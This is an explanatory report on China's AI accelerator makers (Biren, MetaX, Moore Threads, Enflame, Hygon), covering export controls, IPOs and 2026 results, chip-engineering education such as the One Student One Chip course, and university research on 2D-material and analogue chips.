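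Running finished CUDA programs directly on another chip would spare customers the conversion, but Nvidia's licence terms forbid using translation layers for that purpose.

Biren is also adding support for Triton and TileLang, open-source languages for writing kernels that are less tied to one company's chips. If developers wrote more kernels in such languages, CUDA would matter less, but chipmakers would still have to supply good compilers.

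### Supporting a model on release day

Chinese chipmakers now compete to support new models on the day they come out, which they call "day 0" adaptation. When SenseTime released its SenseNova Loop-9B model on 17 November 2026, more than ten chipmakers had it running. *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands* (Chen, 2026) names Biren, Cambricon, Hygon, Kunlunxin, Moore Threads, MetaX and Huawei among them.

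To support a model, engineers first find the operations that their library lacks or handles badly, and write kernels for them. They decide where to keep the model's parameters in memory and, for a large model, how to divide it among chips. They also check that the answers match those from the developer's own hardware. Doing this by release day would be difficult unless the developer shared the model in advance. According to Chen's article in the state-run Global Times, Chinese chipmakers are taking part in the release process, and model developers are adapting their designs to Chinese chips.

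SenseNova Loop-9B was a fairly easy test. If "9B" means nine billion parameters, as it usually does, the model takes up 18 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and fits on one accelerator, so nobody had to make hundreds of chips work together. Release-day support also shows only that a model runs, not how fast or at what cost. Chen Jing, an analyst at a technology research institute, told the newspaper that the adaptations mainly help with inference, or running a trained model. Training a very large model takes far more computing power, memory and fast connections between chips.

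Biren Technology's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) lists release-day support for dozens of models, including large ones such as DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K2.6. The company also reports that customers have trained models on clusters of a thousand of its cards, with the same accuracy as on established products and at higher speed. It does not name the products in that comparison, so the speed claim is hard to judge.

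Biren now uses AI agents to analyse new models and tune kernels for them, and reports that this substantially shortens the work. Agents could weaken Nvidia's position more than any conversion tool, because CUDA's advantage rests on programmers' labour, which agents are making cheaper. Nvidia can use agents too, but they help it less because its software is already ahead.

### Biren's BR100

Biren presented the BR100 in August 2022 and claimed a world record in computing power, according to Fortune's *AI chip designer Biren's shares surge 76% on debut in Hong Kong* (2026). The chip had 77 billion transistors, nearly as many as Nvidia's new H100. TSMC was to make it with a 7-nanometre process, a generation behind the H100's.

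The transistors took up 1,074 square millimetres, but a lithography machine can print at most about 858 at once. Biren's engineers therefore split the chip into two dies, called chiplets, and joined them in one package. Few companies had used chiplets in an AI accelerator at the time.

On paper, the BR100 could do 1,024 trillion 16-bit operations per second, compared with 312 trillion for Nvidia's A100, then the standard chip for AI. But the BR100 had only 64 gigabytes of memory, with a speed of 1.64 terabytes per second, while the larger version of the A100 had 80 gigabytes and a speed of about 2 terabytes per second. The BR100 might well have been slower than the A100 at work that depends on memory speed, such as generating text for one user.

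Biren also entered a smaller, single-die version, the BR104, in MLPerf, an industry benchmark. It beat the A100 on the two tests Biren chose, image recognition and an older language model. The design therefore performed well in practice, at least on programs that Biren's engineers had time to tune.

In October 2022, the United States restricted chips that combined high computing power with a transfer rate of at least 600 gigabytes per second to other chips. The BR100 had eight links of 64 gigabytes per second each, plus a standard connection of 128:

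$$8 \times 64 + 128 = 640$$

The rule also applied to chips that TSMC made for Chinese customers, and within weeks TSMC had reportedly stopped work for Biren. In November the Financial Times reported that Biren had lowered the transfer rate on its website to 576 gigabytes per second. That is exactly the rate with one link fewer:

$$7 \times 64 + 128 = 576$$

If Biren only disabled a link, the change was cheap, because designers can switch off part of a chip without paying for new masks. The arithmetic circuits would have been as fast as before, so only customers who connected many chips to train large models would have noticed much difference. Nvidia did something similar with the A800, a version of the A100 with slower links for the Chinese market.

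The United States closed this route in October 2023. It stopped using the transfer rate as a test and put Biren and Moore Threads on the Entity List. Foreign foundries now needed a US licence to supply either company, whatever the chip's specifications. Li, Yeung and Pacheco report in *Ex-Nvidia manager is billionaire after blockbuster China IPO* that Moore Threads had to cut jobs. Biren lost Xu Lingjie, a co-founder who had worked at Nvidia and Alibaba. Senior GPU architects are scarce in China, so losing one hurts a young company.

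### Finding another manufacturer

The BR100's specifications were worth little to Biren without a factory to make the chip. The company had revenue of just 499,000 yuan in 2022 and 62 million in 2023, while its operating loss was more than 1.1 billion yuan in each year. Investors backed by the Guangzhou government pledged $280 million in 2023, which helped it survive.

Biren turned more to Chinese suppliers after it was added to the Entity List, according to Tom's Hardware's *Biren kicks off Hong Kong IPO*. Biren's stated mission now includes chips "manufactured in China". SMIC, which has a 7-nanometre process, is the most likely foundry, and moving there would have meant redoing much of the chip's layout.

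Biren finally sold chips in quantity with the BR106 and BR166. Revenue rose to 337 million yuan in 2024 and 1.03 billion in 2025. The next series, the BR20X, is due in 2026. At mid-year, Biren was still preparing for mass production and had paid suppliers 1.53 billion yuan in advance, more than three times as much as six months earlier.

MetaX had more time to prepare because the United States did not list it in 2023. Reuters reported in June 2024 that MetaX and Enflame had submitted less powerful designs to TSMC to keep using its factories. Ma (2026) reports in *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* that MetaX's newer C600 is made using an entirely domestic process and entered mass production in May 2026. Its successor, the C700, is still in development.

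The description "entirely domestic" probably does not cover the C600's memory. MetaX designed the chip to use HBM3E, a recent generation of HBM that Chinese companies do not yet make in volume. MetaX may have a stockpile of foreign memory or a supplier it has not named. In either case, the C600 is better evidence of progress in making logic dies than of a complete Chinese supply chain.

### Share sales and results

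Investors were eager to buy shares in these companies. The Shanghai Stock Exchange accepted Moore Threads' application on 30 June 2025, and the company received permission to list 122 days later, according to *估值高达537亿元 摩尔线程靠啥撑？* (2025). The offer price valued it at 53.7 billion yuan. Its shares closed 425 per cent higher on their first day of trading, 5 December. MetaX's rose 693 per cent on their first day later that month, and Biren's rose 76 per cent in Hong Kong on 2 January 2026, according to Zhitong Finance's *A-share subscription* (2026).

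Biren raised HK$5.58 billion, or about $717 million, in its Hong Kong IPO (The Star, *China AI chip firm Biren raises US$717mil in Hong Kong IPO*, 2026). It sold another HK$7 billion of new shares in July. Enflame, backed by the internet company Tencent, followed with a Shanghai IPO in September. It had approval to raise 6 billion yuan (Huang, *Tencent-Backed AI Chipmaker Enflame Gets Shanghai Bourse’s Go-Ahead for USD888 Million IPO*, 2026).

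The table shows the companies' results for 2026 so far. Biren's figures come from its interim results, and the others come from *国产GPU三季报暴增1773%* (2026), a summary of the third-quarter reports by the trade site RFID世界网.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Revenue (million yuan) | Net profit or loss (million yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore Threads | January–September | 3,289 | 38 |
| MetaX | January–September | 2,824 | 639 |
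| Enflame | January–September | 2,332 | −754 |
| Biren | January–June | 1,236 | −377 |

The companies' revenue is growing very fast. Moore Threads' revenue was more than four times as high as a year earlier, and Biren's was 21 times as high, though it had sold almost nothing in the first half of 2025. They are still small. Moore Threads, MetaX and Enflame together took in 8.4 billion yuan in nine months, less than Cambricon alone.

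Moore Threads made a profit in 2026, although its prospectus had forecast one in 2027 at the earliest, but one-off items contributed to that profit. Without them, it lost 131 million yuan over the nine months, according to 上海证券报's *单季扣非净利润转正 境内外机构加仓国产GPU龙头* (2026), though it made 20 million in the third quarter. 卜 (2026) calculated in *摩尔线程Q3营收同比增长1773.9%，归母净利润4926万元扭亏为盈* that the company's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of what it sells, fell from about 62 to 54 per cent.

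Moore Threads' operations also used 3.3 billion yuan more cash than they brought in. Much of the money went into inventory, which the company, like Cambricon, has been buying in advance. By the end of September its inventory was worth 3.36 billion yuan, more than its revenue for the year to date.

MetaX reported a profit of 612 million yuan for the first half of 2026, according to Yicai's *China's GPU Sector Advances in First Half* (2026). All of that profit came from one-off items. Without them, the nine-month and third-quarter figures imply a first-half loss of about 49 million yuan. In the third quarter, MetaX made a profit of 308 million yuan excluding one-off items. It had lost 1.4 billion yuan in 2024 and 789 million in 2025, when it spent 62 per cent of its revenue on research and development, according to the annual summary published under its Chinese name, 沐曦股份 (2026).

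Biren's accounts, by contrast, overstate how much its business lost. It reported a loss of 16.5 billion yuan for 2025, about 16 times its revenue, but 15.5 billion of that was a bookkeeping effect. Some early investors had the right to make Biren buy back their shares. As the shares rose in value, accounting rules required Biren to record a larger debt, which disappeared when the company listed. Excluding this and two smaller items, Biren lost 874 million yuan.

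Revenue is a poor measure of how many chips these companies ship, because prices vary and a sale often includes servers and networking. Biren reports its deliveries by cluster size, including one cluster of 2,048 cards at a national computing centre. MetaX had sold about 25,000 GPUs in total when it applied to list in mid-2025. JD Cloud, part of the online retailer JD.com, plans to build a cluster of 100,000 Moore Threads cards. Delivering them would test Moore Threads' chips and engineers far more than anything the four companies have reported so far.

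### Hygon's licence and the internet companies' own teams

Hygon started with a design licensed from AMD. In 2016 AMD agreed to license its server processor technology to joint ventures with a Chinese investment company for $293 million plus royalties. Hygon's first processor, in 2018, was nearly identical to AMD's, apart from circuits for Chinese encryption standards. The United States put Hygon and the joint ventures on the Entity List in June 2019, and AMD stopped helping. Zhang Linglan left Hygon's Austin laboratory three months later and soon joined Biren. Hygon's engineers had a complete, working design to study but had to develop later generations themselves. The company's revenue was 9.16 billion yuan in 2024, about 12 times MetaX's. Hygon also sells AI accelerators, with software based on AMD's alternative to CUDA. AMD publishes most of that software openly, so Hygon can keep learning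 from it without a licence.

Baidu and Alibaba, two of China's largest internet companies, built chip teams to serve their own data centres. Baidu's engineers began with reprogrammable chips in the early 2010s and in 2018 announced their first Kunlun accelerator, which Samsung manufactured. Baidu turned the team into a separate company, Kunlunxin, in 2021. Alibaba formed T-Head in 2018 by combining a chip designer it had bought with its own researchers. T-Head's first AI chip sorted product photos for Alibaba's shopping site, and Alibaba said the chip cut the time needed to sort a day's billion images from an hour to five minutes. Like Google's TPU engineers, both teams could ask colleagues what the software needed. They also had a guaranteed first customer, whereas Biren spent years looking for one.

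## Teaching chip design: new university schools and the One Student One Chip course

Biren, MetaX and Moore Threads hired their chief architects from Nvidia, AMD and similar firms, but a limited number of Chinese engineers have had such jobs. Most of the others will have to learn in China. In December 2020 the government made chip engineering a separate university discipline. A free course called One Student One Chip lets students design a processor and sometimes get it manufactured. Companies still complain of a shortage of engineers, yet many recent graduates struggle to find work.

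### A first-level discipline

Chinese universities award graduate degrees and assess staff according to an official list of "first-level disciplines". On 30 December 2020, the State Council's Academic Degrees Committee and the Ministry of Education added integrated circuit science and engineering to the list. They put it in a new interdisciplinary category, where the only other entry was national security studies, according to the notice reprinted by Henan University of Technology.

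Until then, chip researchers had belonged to various lower-level fields, mainly within electronic science and technology. Feng Shiwei, a professor at Beijing University of Technology, told China Electronics News in January 2021 that this had caused several problems. Students need physics, chemistry and materials science to understand chipmaking, but the departments teaching them did not coordinate. Universities also judged chip specialists by the standards of other fields, which made it harder to hire good teachers. For example, an engineer who has spent ten years improving an etching step may have published few papers.

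The most direct effect of the change was that universities could now apply to award doctorates in the subject itself, under requirements set by a national panel of chip specialists. Fudan University in Shanghai had tested the idea in 2019. By the end of 2021, three universities in Nanjing had the right to award these doctorates, according to the chip news site 集微网. Sun Yat-sen University's *集成电路科学与工程（140100）学术学位博士研究生培养方案* (2025) sets out a typical four-year programme.

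Teaching posts were harder to reform. Zhang Duanhong, a higher education researcher at Tongji University, pointed out that nearly all the teachers would come from older disciplines. He thought universities would need joint appointments and reviewers who would not simply apply the old standards.

The notice did not come with a budget. Official status makes it easier for the state to invest in a subject, but much of the money came through a separate programme, started in 2019, that pays for laboratories where universities and companies train students and do research together. Denis Simon of the University of North Carolina described the programme in testimony to a US congressional commission. In *The Training, Education, and Deployment of Semiconductor/IC Talent in China*, he puts the support at between 200 million yuan for Xiamen University and 470 million for Fudan.

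### The new schools

At least 12 universities opened schools of integrated circuits in 2021, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's semiconductor self-sufficiency drive needs to strengthen development of talent and skills*. Tsinghua University opened one in April, with institutes for nanoelectronics, chip design and manufacturing. The school shares staff with other departments to cover subjects such as chipmaking equipment and materials.

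Tsinghua had taught semiconductors since 1956 and had trained about 4,200 specialists by the time the school opened. More than 80 per cent of those who graduated between 2017 and 2021 went into the chip industry or chip research. One of its courses has lecturers from SMIC, the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, and the American toolmaker Lam Research. Burn Lin, who invented immersion lithography, teaches that subject. (Immersion machines are DUV machines that shine their light through a layer of water to print finer patterns.)

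Tsinghua's students can also make devices themselves. The university has a 1,200-square-metre clean room with more than 200 machines and 30 technicians. The facility can take a 4-inch wafer through the whole process and handle some steps on 8-inch wafers. Advanced factories use 12-inch wafers, which have nine times the area of 4-inch ones. Students can learn what each step does there, but they cannot practise keeping thousands of large wafers identical.

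Peking University's School of Integrated Circuits covers a similar range of subjects, from new kinds of transistor to design software. One of its undergraduates told the South China Morning Post that the course on manufacturing technology was 15 or 20 years out of date. The student wanted to become a chip designer and thought a bachelor's degree would lead only to a low-paid job.

Some universities have tried to shorten the route to a doctorate. The University of Electronic Science and Technology of China in Chengdu selects students in their first year for a programme that can continue to a doctorate. Each student has one mentor at the university and another outside it.

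Teaching is weaker at many other institutions. Simon says that more than 100 universities offered a chip major by 2023, but counts only 42 as high-end. Many had old textbooks, teachers with little contact with industry and no production equipment for students to practise on. Nanjing Integrated Circuit University, founded in October 2020, follows a very different model. It awards certificates instead of degrees, and senior engineers from local companies teach the classes.

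### Five students and one chip

Bao Yungang, a researcher at ICT, started One Student One Chip in August 2019. He had found that only 4 per cent of first authors at leading computer architecture conferences from 2008 to 2017 worked at Chinese institutions. After the United States put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, he decided that undergraduates should learn by designing a processor and getting it made, as Zhang Gailun reports in *五位本科生4个月造出芯片毕业!新的后续来了……*.

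The first participants were five final-year students at the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences. They had already passed ICT's selection camp for graduate students, so they were not typical undergraduates. They had to design a processor that could run the Linux operating system. They used RISC-V, an instruction set that requires no paid licence.

According to the project page of their team, OSCPU, the students started from a simple 32-bit RISC-V processor that a doctoral student in Bao's group had written for teaching at Nanjing University, and extended it to 64 bits. The teachers had chosen the tools and the manufacturing process. The students wrote the logic design but did not turn it into a physical layout.

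They spent much of their time finding mistakes. Zhang Linjun was responsible for the prefetcher, which fetches data before the processor needs it. She connected it to the smallest and fastest cache, which slowed the processor. She spent a month looking for the error before somebody suggested moving the prefetcher to the next cache, which solved the problem. Jin Yue worked on the circuits that connect the processor to other devices. When a test failed, he could not tell whether the fault was in his test software or in one of five controllers taken from open-source projects.

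In an ordinary course, a design only has to pass the teacher's tests. These students had to think of the tests themselves.

They finished the design in December 2019, after four months. SMIC manufactured it with a 110-nanometre process, a technology from the early 2000s, and the chips arrived in April 2020. The first few produced no output. The team found that a wrongly connected power wire on the circuit board had burned them out. A wrong clock setting caused more problems, but by 2 June one student could run Linux on the chip at his online thesis defence. All five went on to graduate school, according to CnTechPost's *RISC-V processor designed by five Chinese university students successfully fabricated* (2020). Bao's group later developed a much faster open-source processor, XiangShan.

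### Later intakes

The second intake, in autumn 2020, had 11 students from several universities, and the five students from the first intake helped to teach them. All 11 completed a tape-out, according to *BOSC*, a history of the course by RISC-V International, which maintains the instruction set.

In July 2021 the organisers opened applications to anyone and received 760 from people at 168 universities. This was far too many for a few teachers to supervise, so students took over most of the teaching. Twenty-seven assistants answered questions and checked progress, four combined the finished processors into larger chips, and five produced the physical layouts. Professional engineers only reviewed the layouts at the end. More than 50 students completed a tape-out.

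The fourth intake attracted 1,753 applicants from 328 institutions. The organisers made the course harder by adding more work on how hardware and software fit together. RISC-V International reports that 215 people continued, with 98 reaching stage B, 101 reaching the later stage A and 16 completing a tape-out. Since the three numbers add up to 215, each person is apparently counted once, at the furthest stage they reached.

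| Stage | Stopped or still working here | Got at least this far | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application or early stages | 1,538 | 1,753 | 100% |
| Stage B | 98 | 215 | 12.3% |
| Stage A | 101 | 117 | 6.7% |
| Tape-out | 16 | 16 | 0.9% |

Nearly nine in ten applicants dropped out or were still at an early stage, which is unsurprising for a free online course. Of the 117 people who reached stage A, only 16, or about one in seven, had completed a tape-out, though some of the others may have finished after the count.

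The fifth intake had 1,744 applicants, including 22 who were still at school. RISC-V International says about as many people completed a tape-out as in the fourth intake. The first five intakes therefore produced roughly 100 people who had taken a processor to tape-out, from about 4,300 participants and applicants.

Demand for the course kept growing, and by August 2025 more than 12,000 people had signed up. Grabinski (2025) reports in *一生一芯 2025 Summer Launch Conference* that students can now start at any time and work through stages lettered from E to A. Xie Biwei, an ICT researcher, explains in *One Student One Chip* (2025) that the course now includes physical layout, which the first five students had left to others. University students who complete stage B can have their chips made for free.

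European universities have found tape-outs hard to organise too. ETH Zurich's chip design class started 2025 with 65 students, who finished 30 layouts. Five of these went to a factory, according to *Croc* (2026), a paper about the class. Pezzarossa, Schoeberl and colleagues explain in *Bringing Chip Tapeout Into University Education* (2026) that a tape-out adds costs and fixed deadlines, and that licence terms can keep some students from using commercial software. At their five universities, student groups each design one part of a shared chip. Each part can be switched off separately, so one group's mistake does not ruin the others' work.

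### What a student chip costs

ICT's support team for the course, called ECOS, has tried to avoid the licence problem by developing its own open-source design software. The team's *Open Source EDA + Open Source IP + Domestic Process* (2025) reports a fourth successful tape-out with such tools on a Chinese 110-nanometre process. The chip is comparable to a common microcontroller, the kind of simple processor that runs a fitness bracelet.

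The team estimates that a chip with about a million logic gates now costs 50,000 to 100,000 yuan in total, and a much smaller one about 10,000. Designs from several groups share a wafer, which spreads the cost of the masks. ECOS also offered free places on a 55-nanometre run for December 2025. The Chinese foundry ICsprout had published its design rules for that process, so students could use them without signing a confidentiality agreement.

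A million gates is roughly four million transistors, while Biren's BR100 has 77 billion. Student designers still learn skills that are useful on a large chip, such as dividing a design among several people, inventing their own tests and tracing a fault through hardware and software. They do not have to connect chiplets, supply high-bandwidth memory or worry much about yield. In November 2025, ICT launched another platform, Wanxin, to offer more students the whole process from design to tape-out (ECOS Team's *The "Wanxin" Open Source Chip Talent Cultivation Platform was Successfully Launched!* (2025)).

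### How large is the shortage?

Chinese industry associations publish white papers on the chip workforce, and newspapers often quote their estimate that China is short of 200,000 chip workers. In the table, the 2019 figures and the 2022 forecast come from China Electronics News, and the 2020 figures come from the South China Morning Post.

| Part of the industry | 2019 | 2020 | Forecast need around 2022 |
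|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 181,200 | 199,600 | 270,400 |
| Manufacturing | 171,900 | 181,200 | 264,300 |
| Packaging and testing | 158,800 | 160,200 | 209,800 |
| Total | 511,900 | 541,000 | 744,500 |

A later white paper put the need at 760,000 people in 2022 or 2023. Subtracting the 2020 workforce gives

$$760{,}000 - 541{,}000 = 219{,}000$$

This is the source of the 200,000 figure, which is a forecast rather than a count of vacancies. The forecasters in the table estimated how fast the industry would grow and how much each worker would produce. Slower growth or higher productivity would make the shortage smaller.

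China had enough students to meet even this forecast. About 210,000 people graduated in chip engineering or related subjects in 2020, but only 13.8 per cent of them, about 29,000, joined the industry. At that rate, filling the gap would take more than seven years, even if nobody retired or left.

Many graduates preferred software. Chen Ying, a partner at a training company, told the South China Morning Post that students found chip jobs hard and not very well paid, while AI and big data offered clearer careers. Others wanted chip jobs but lacked the skills. Private schools began offering courses of several months for 20,000 to 30,000 yuan, but employers were often disappointed with their graduates too, according to Simon.

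Pay has since improved. *China's AI talent demand spreads into chips, rare earths, and new materials* (DIGITIMES, July 2026) reported that graduate salaries in subjects such as semiconductors and materials were rising relative to those in computer science and software engineering.

### "Hundreds of thousands" of AI hardware professionals

Chen Yunji, one of the researchers behind DianNao, is much more optimistic about the supply of engineers. In *Young talent drives China's AI chip innovation*, Chen (2025) writes that he and his colleagues started China's first course on AI chips in 2020, and that more than 100 universities have since introduced similar ones. As a result, he says, China can train "hundreds of thousands of professionals each year" with comprehensive expertise in AI hardware.

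The spread of the courses is an achievement. An engineer who has studied both an accelerator's circuits and its software is better prepared for a job at Cambricon than one who has studied only circuits. But the figure of "hundreds of thousands" is hard to believe. It means at least 200,000, so 100 universities would each have to train 2,000 people a year. Tsinghua took 65 years to train about 4,000 chip specialists, and China's entire chip design workforce in 2020 was just under 200,000.

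If each of the 100 universities taught 100 students a year, the total would be 10,000. That would still be a lot for a young field, though most would have passed only one course. Chen's figure makes more sense as a count of all graduates in chip-related subjects. Few of them could be called AI hardware professionals, and far fewer have had a chip they designed manufactured.

### Many openings, few for beginners

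Chip companies advertised 22.2 per cent more new jobs in the first nine months of 2026 than a year earlier, according to data from the recruitment site Liepin reported in Yicai Global's *China’s Chip Talent Market Splits as Experience Trumps Degrees*. The average salary offered rose 8.8 per cent to 291,900 yuan ($43,738).

Openings for chiplet specialists grew by 211.2 per cent, and their average salary was 649,500 yuan. Openings in advanced packaging grew by 134.6 per cent. Chiplet openings probably grew from a small base, since few Chinese companies worked on chiplets until recently, but the salaries suggest real demand.

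Enflame offered up to 1.8 million yuan a year for an architect to design the connections between chiplets, and required more than ten years of experience in chip architecture. An employee of another AI chip company estimated that only 200 to 300 people in China were truly qualified, and that leading companies had already hired most of them. This is one insider's guess, but a small number is plausible because someone with ten years of experience in 2026 must have started by 2016, the year Cambricon was founded and before any of the "four little dragons" existed.

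A recent doctoral graduate in microelectronics from a well-known university told Yicai Global that people with such degrees had found jobs very quickly four years earlier. Since then, the number of graduates has surged, and companies have begun to demand directly relevant experience. About 62 per cent of the openings required three to ten years of experience.

China can therefore have too many beginners and too few experienced engineers at the same time. Universities can admit more students within a year, but Wang Pan, co-founder of a chip company, says an engineer needs three to five years of project work to become fully capable. Undergraduates who entered the new schools in 2021 typically graduated in 2025. If they found jobs straight away, they will have three to five years of experience between 2028 and 2030, and ten years in 2035.

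Individual companies have little reason to train beginners. A beginner takes up the time of senior engineers, who are already scarce, and may leave for a competitor once trained. Simon cites a survey by the recruitment firm 51job, which found that chip companies hired 236,000 people on the open job market in 2021 and only 67,000 from universities. Hiring an engineer from a competitor leaves the competitor with a vacancy. The co-founder of a training school described people who had worked for three companies and tripled their salaries without creating much value for any employer. Some companies have also looked for experienced engineers abroad.

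### Why factories lose engineers to design firms

Manufacturers also lose engineers to design firms. In 2022 an engineer called Adam told the Shanghai magazine Sixth Tone why he had left one of China's most advanced production lines. He had worked shifts of nearly ten hours in a full-body suit, with his phone in a locker. A design company offered him almost 80 per cent more pay and a desk job from ten to six (Sixth Tone's *As China Races to Build Chips, Chipmakers Face ‘Serious Brain Drain’*).

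Design firms could afford this because investors were giving them a lot of money and they had no factories to pay for. A foundry has to spend heavily on machines before it sells anything, and Chinese foundries, which depended largely on state funding, kept staff costs down. In 2021 pay in chip manufacturing was rising by 10 to 15 per cent a year, little more than half as fast as in other parts of the industry.

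SMIC lost 17 per cent of its employees in 2020. Almost 70 per cent of those who left had worked in Shanghai or Beijing, where it had its three most advanced plants. If 17 per cent of a team left every year, and everyone was equally likely to go, only 39 per cent of the original members would remain after five years. New recruits can cover the leavers' shifts but lack their tacit knowledge of the machines. Experience matters most for work such as making more advanced chips on machines designed for 28-nanometre processes, which an engineer called Sandy told Sixth Tone her colleagues were trying to do.

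The workforce figures show the same problem. Manufacturers needed to add about 31,000 people a year to meet the forecast for 2022, but they added only 9,300 in 2020. Design firms added 18,400 of the 30,000 they needed.

The new university courses may widen this difference, because design is much cheaper to teach than manufacturing. A student can design a processor on a laptop with free software and have it made for the price of a car, while few universities can afford a production line for teaching. Factories also need many workers without degrees. Nearly half of SMIC's employees did not have one at the end of 2019. But an industry analyst told the South China Morning Post that chip companies prefer to work with famous universities and that vocational colleges receive too little support.

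## University chip research and how much of it reaches production

Chinese universities and state institutes publish more chip research than those of any other country. Much of it deals with materials or ways of computing that no factory yet uses for AI chips. An AI accelerator has millions of times more transistors than some record-breaking laboratory devices. A few research groups have gone beyond publishing by giving away their designs or starting companies.

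### Counting papers

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, counted about 475,000 papers on chip design and fabrication from 2018 to 2023. According to ETO's *The state of global chip research*, 34 per cent had authors at Chinese institutions. China published more papers than the next three countries combined, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences published 14,387. Among the most-cited tenth of each year's papers, the Chinese share was 50 per cent.

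| Authors' institutions | Share of all papers | Share of most-cited tenth | Chance that a paper is in the most-cited tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 34% | 50% | 14.7% |
| United States | 15% | 22% | 14.7% |
| Europe | 18% | 17% | 9.4% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. For China, it is 10 per cent × 50 ÷ 34. A Chinese paper is no more likely than an American one to be among the most cited, so China's lead in most-cited papers comes from publishing more. These figures are rough because some papers in ETO's database lack information about where the authors work.

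ETO counts only public research with an English title or abstract, so it misses some papers in Chinese, and China's real total is probably higher. It also leaves out patents and companies' internal research, which is a serious gap because so much chip work happens in industry.

Papers also tend to be cited more when other researchers can work on the same subject in a university laboratory. Several of the ten most-cited papers are about two-dimensional materials such as graphene, which are only a few atoms thick. ETO's *Hot topics in chip design and fabrication research* identifies 28 large, fast-growing groups of papers related to chips. Many of these groups cover possible alternatives to conventional silicon chips, including circuits modelled on the brain and chips that use light.

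### Fudan's two-dimensional processor

A transistor is a switch in which the voltage on a gate controls whether current can flow through a channel. When the channel is very short, the gate loses control of the part farthest from it, and current leaks through even when the switch is off. Molybdenum disulphide forms a channel three atoms thick, so the gate can control all of it.

In April 2025 a team at Fudan University led by Zhou Peng and Bao Wenzhong presented WUJI, a 32-bit RISC-V processor with 5,900 transistors made from a two-dimensional semiconductor. The previous record for a processor made from this kind of material was 115 transistors, according to China Daily's *Fudan team develops new kind of chips* (2025).

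Zhang reports in *World’s first 1-nanometre RISC-V chip made in China with 2D materials* that the WUJI chip is less than one nanometre thick. Thickness has little to do with how many transistors fit on a wafer, so this figure doesn't show that WUJI is more advanced than the best silicon chips. Its channels are 3 micrometres (3,000 nanometres) long, according to Semiconductor Today's *RISC processor based on 2D semiconductor FETs* (2025). Zhang and Li (2025) show in *A RISC-V 32-bit microprocessor on two-dimensional semiconductor platform* that each die measures 6 by 6 millimetres. WUJI therefore has about 160 transistors per square millimetre, compared with 72 million on Biren's BR100.

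The WUJI processor runs at 1 kilohertz and uses 0.43 milliwatts. It handles numbers one bit at a time to save transistors, so adding two 32-bit numbers takes at least 32 cycles, and it can do about 30 additions a second. The team used it to calculate 1946 + 25 = 1971, the year Intel released its first commercial microprocessor, the 4004. WUJI has more than twice as many transistors as the 4004, but its clock is several hundred times slower. Its designers intended it for small connected devices, where low power matters more than speed.

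Yield is a bigger obstacle than speed. Of the individual transistors, 99.92 per cent worked. If faults were random, a 64-bit register with 1,152 transistors should have worked in 40 per cent of cases:

$$0.9992^{1152} \approx 0.40$$

Only 7 per cent of the registers worked. Some transistors that passed on their own must have failed as part of a circuit, perhaps because of faulty wiring or mismatched switching voltages. The researchers blamed unstable tools and a cleanroom that was less clean than a factory's. About one WUJI transistor in 1,250 was faulty. For half of all chips as large as the BR100 to work without spare parts, only about one transistor in 110 billion could be faulty.

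WUJI also has only n-type transistors, which makes its circuits slower and less efficient. Ordinary silicon chips pair n-type transistors with p-type ones, so that one of each pair is always off and almost no current flows while the circuit is idle. The Fudan team could not adjust the transistors' switching voltage by implanting ions, as silicon factories do, because the material is too thin. It used two different gate metals instead, aluminium and gold. Silicon factories avoid gold because it contaminates their wafers.

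### Yuanjiwei's plan for 2029

Bao Wenzhong is now chairman of Yuanjiwei (Shanghai AtomIC Technology in English), a Shanghai start-up trying to turn this research into a manufacturing process. In July 2026 the company launched what it calls the world's first 8-inch pilot line for two-dimensional semiconductors, according to *China launches first 8-inch 2D chip line to bypass EUV limits* (Li, 2026). *中新創啟用首條 2D 半導體試產線！拚三年內擺脫 EUV、實現 5 奈米等效晶片* (TechNews, 2026) reports that Yuanjiwei completed the line in January and spent about half a year adjusting the machines and the process.

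An 8-inch wafer has four times the area of the wafers used for WUJI. The production line covers every step from preparing the material to finishing the chip. *Chinese chip start-up launches 8-inch production line pilot for 2D chips* (Jiang, 2026) reports that Yuanjiwei expects to use the line to develop "5-nanometre equivalent" chips by 2029 without EUV machines.

Yuanjiwei is still at an early stage. CNews' *Китай запускает производство чипов по норме 5 нм без EUV-машин* (2026) reports that the company's current design kit, the set of rules and models that chip designers need, is version 0.1 and covers a 500-nanometre process. Yuanjiwei plans to reach the 90-nanometre class by the end of 2026 and 28 nanometres in 2027. The silicon industry took roughly 27 years to go from 500 to 5 nanometres.

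Yuanjiwei can move faster than the silicon industry did because it can use existing machines to print and etch its circuits, but it has to learn for itself how to grow a flawless layer three atoms thick over a whole wafer and connect metal wires to it. The pilot line will help because its engineers can repeat each step far more often than the Fudan researchers could.

"Equivalent" is also imprecise. Process names no longer correspond to any particular dimension of a chip, so Yuanjiwei could claim equivalence by matching a 5-nanometre chip's power consumption with much larger transistors. Such a chip might suit a sensor, but an AI accelerator needs tens of billions of transistors, and larger ones would take up too much space.

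### Peking University's analogue chip

DianNao's designers saved energy by moving less data to and from memory. Sun Zhong's group at Peking University does the calculations inside the memory, using continuously varying voltages and currents instead of ones and zeros.

The group uses resistive memory. Each cell stores a number as a conductance, a measure of how easily current flows through it. The cells sit at the crossings of a grid of wires. If $V_j$ is the voltage on column $j$ and $G_{ij}$ the conductance of the cell where it crosses row $i$, the current in the row is

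$$I_i = \sum_j G_{ij} V_j$$

The grid multiplies a matrix by a list of numbers in a single step. With amplifiers that feed the result back into the grid, it can also do the reverse and solve the equation $Ax = b$ for $x$. The circuit settles at the voltages that would produce a given set of currents. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026), a review that Sun co-wrote, describes both methods.

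Analogue circuits are fast but inaccurate. The Peking team therefore used one circuit for a quick approximate answer and a second to refine it, according to Live Science's *China solves 'century-old problem' with new analog chip*. Suppose a circuit has to solve $3x = 6$, but its answers are always 10 per cent too high, so it returns 2.2. Multiplying accurately gives 3 × 2.2 = 6.6, which is 0.6 too much. The circuit then solves $3x = -0.6$ and returns −0.22. Adding this to 2.2 gives 1.98, and the next round gives 2.002. Each round cuts the error to a tenth of its previous size, although the circuit is still 10 per cent off.

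The multiplication in between has to be precise, however. Engineers can achieve this by splitting each number across several cells. For example, six cells that can each hold 16 levels can store a 24-bit number.

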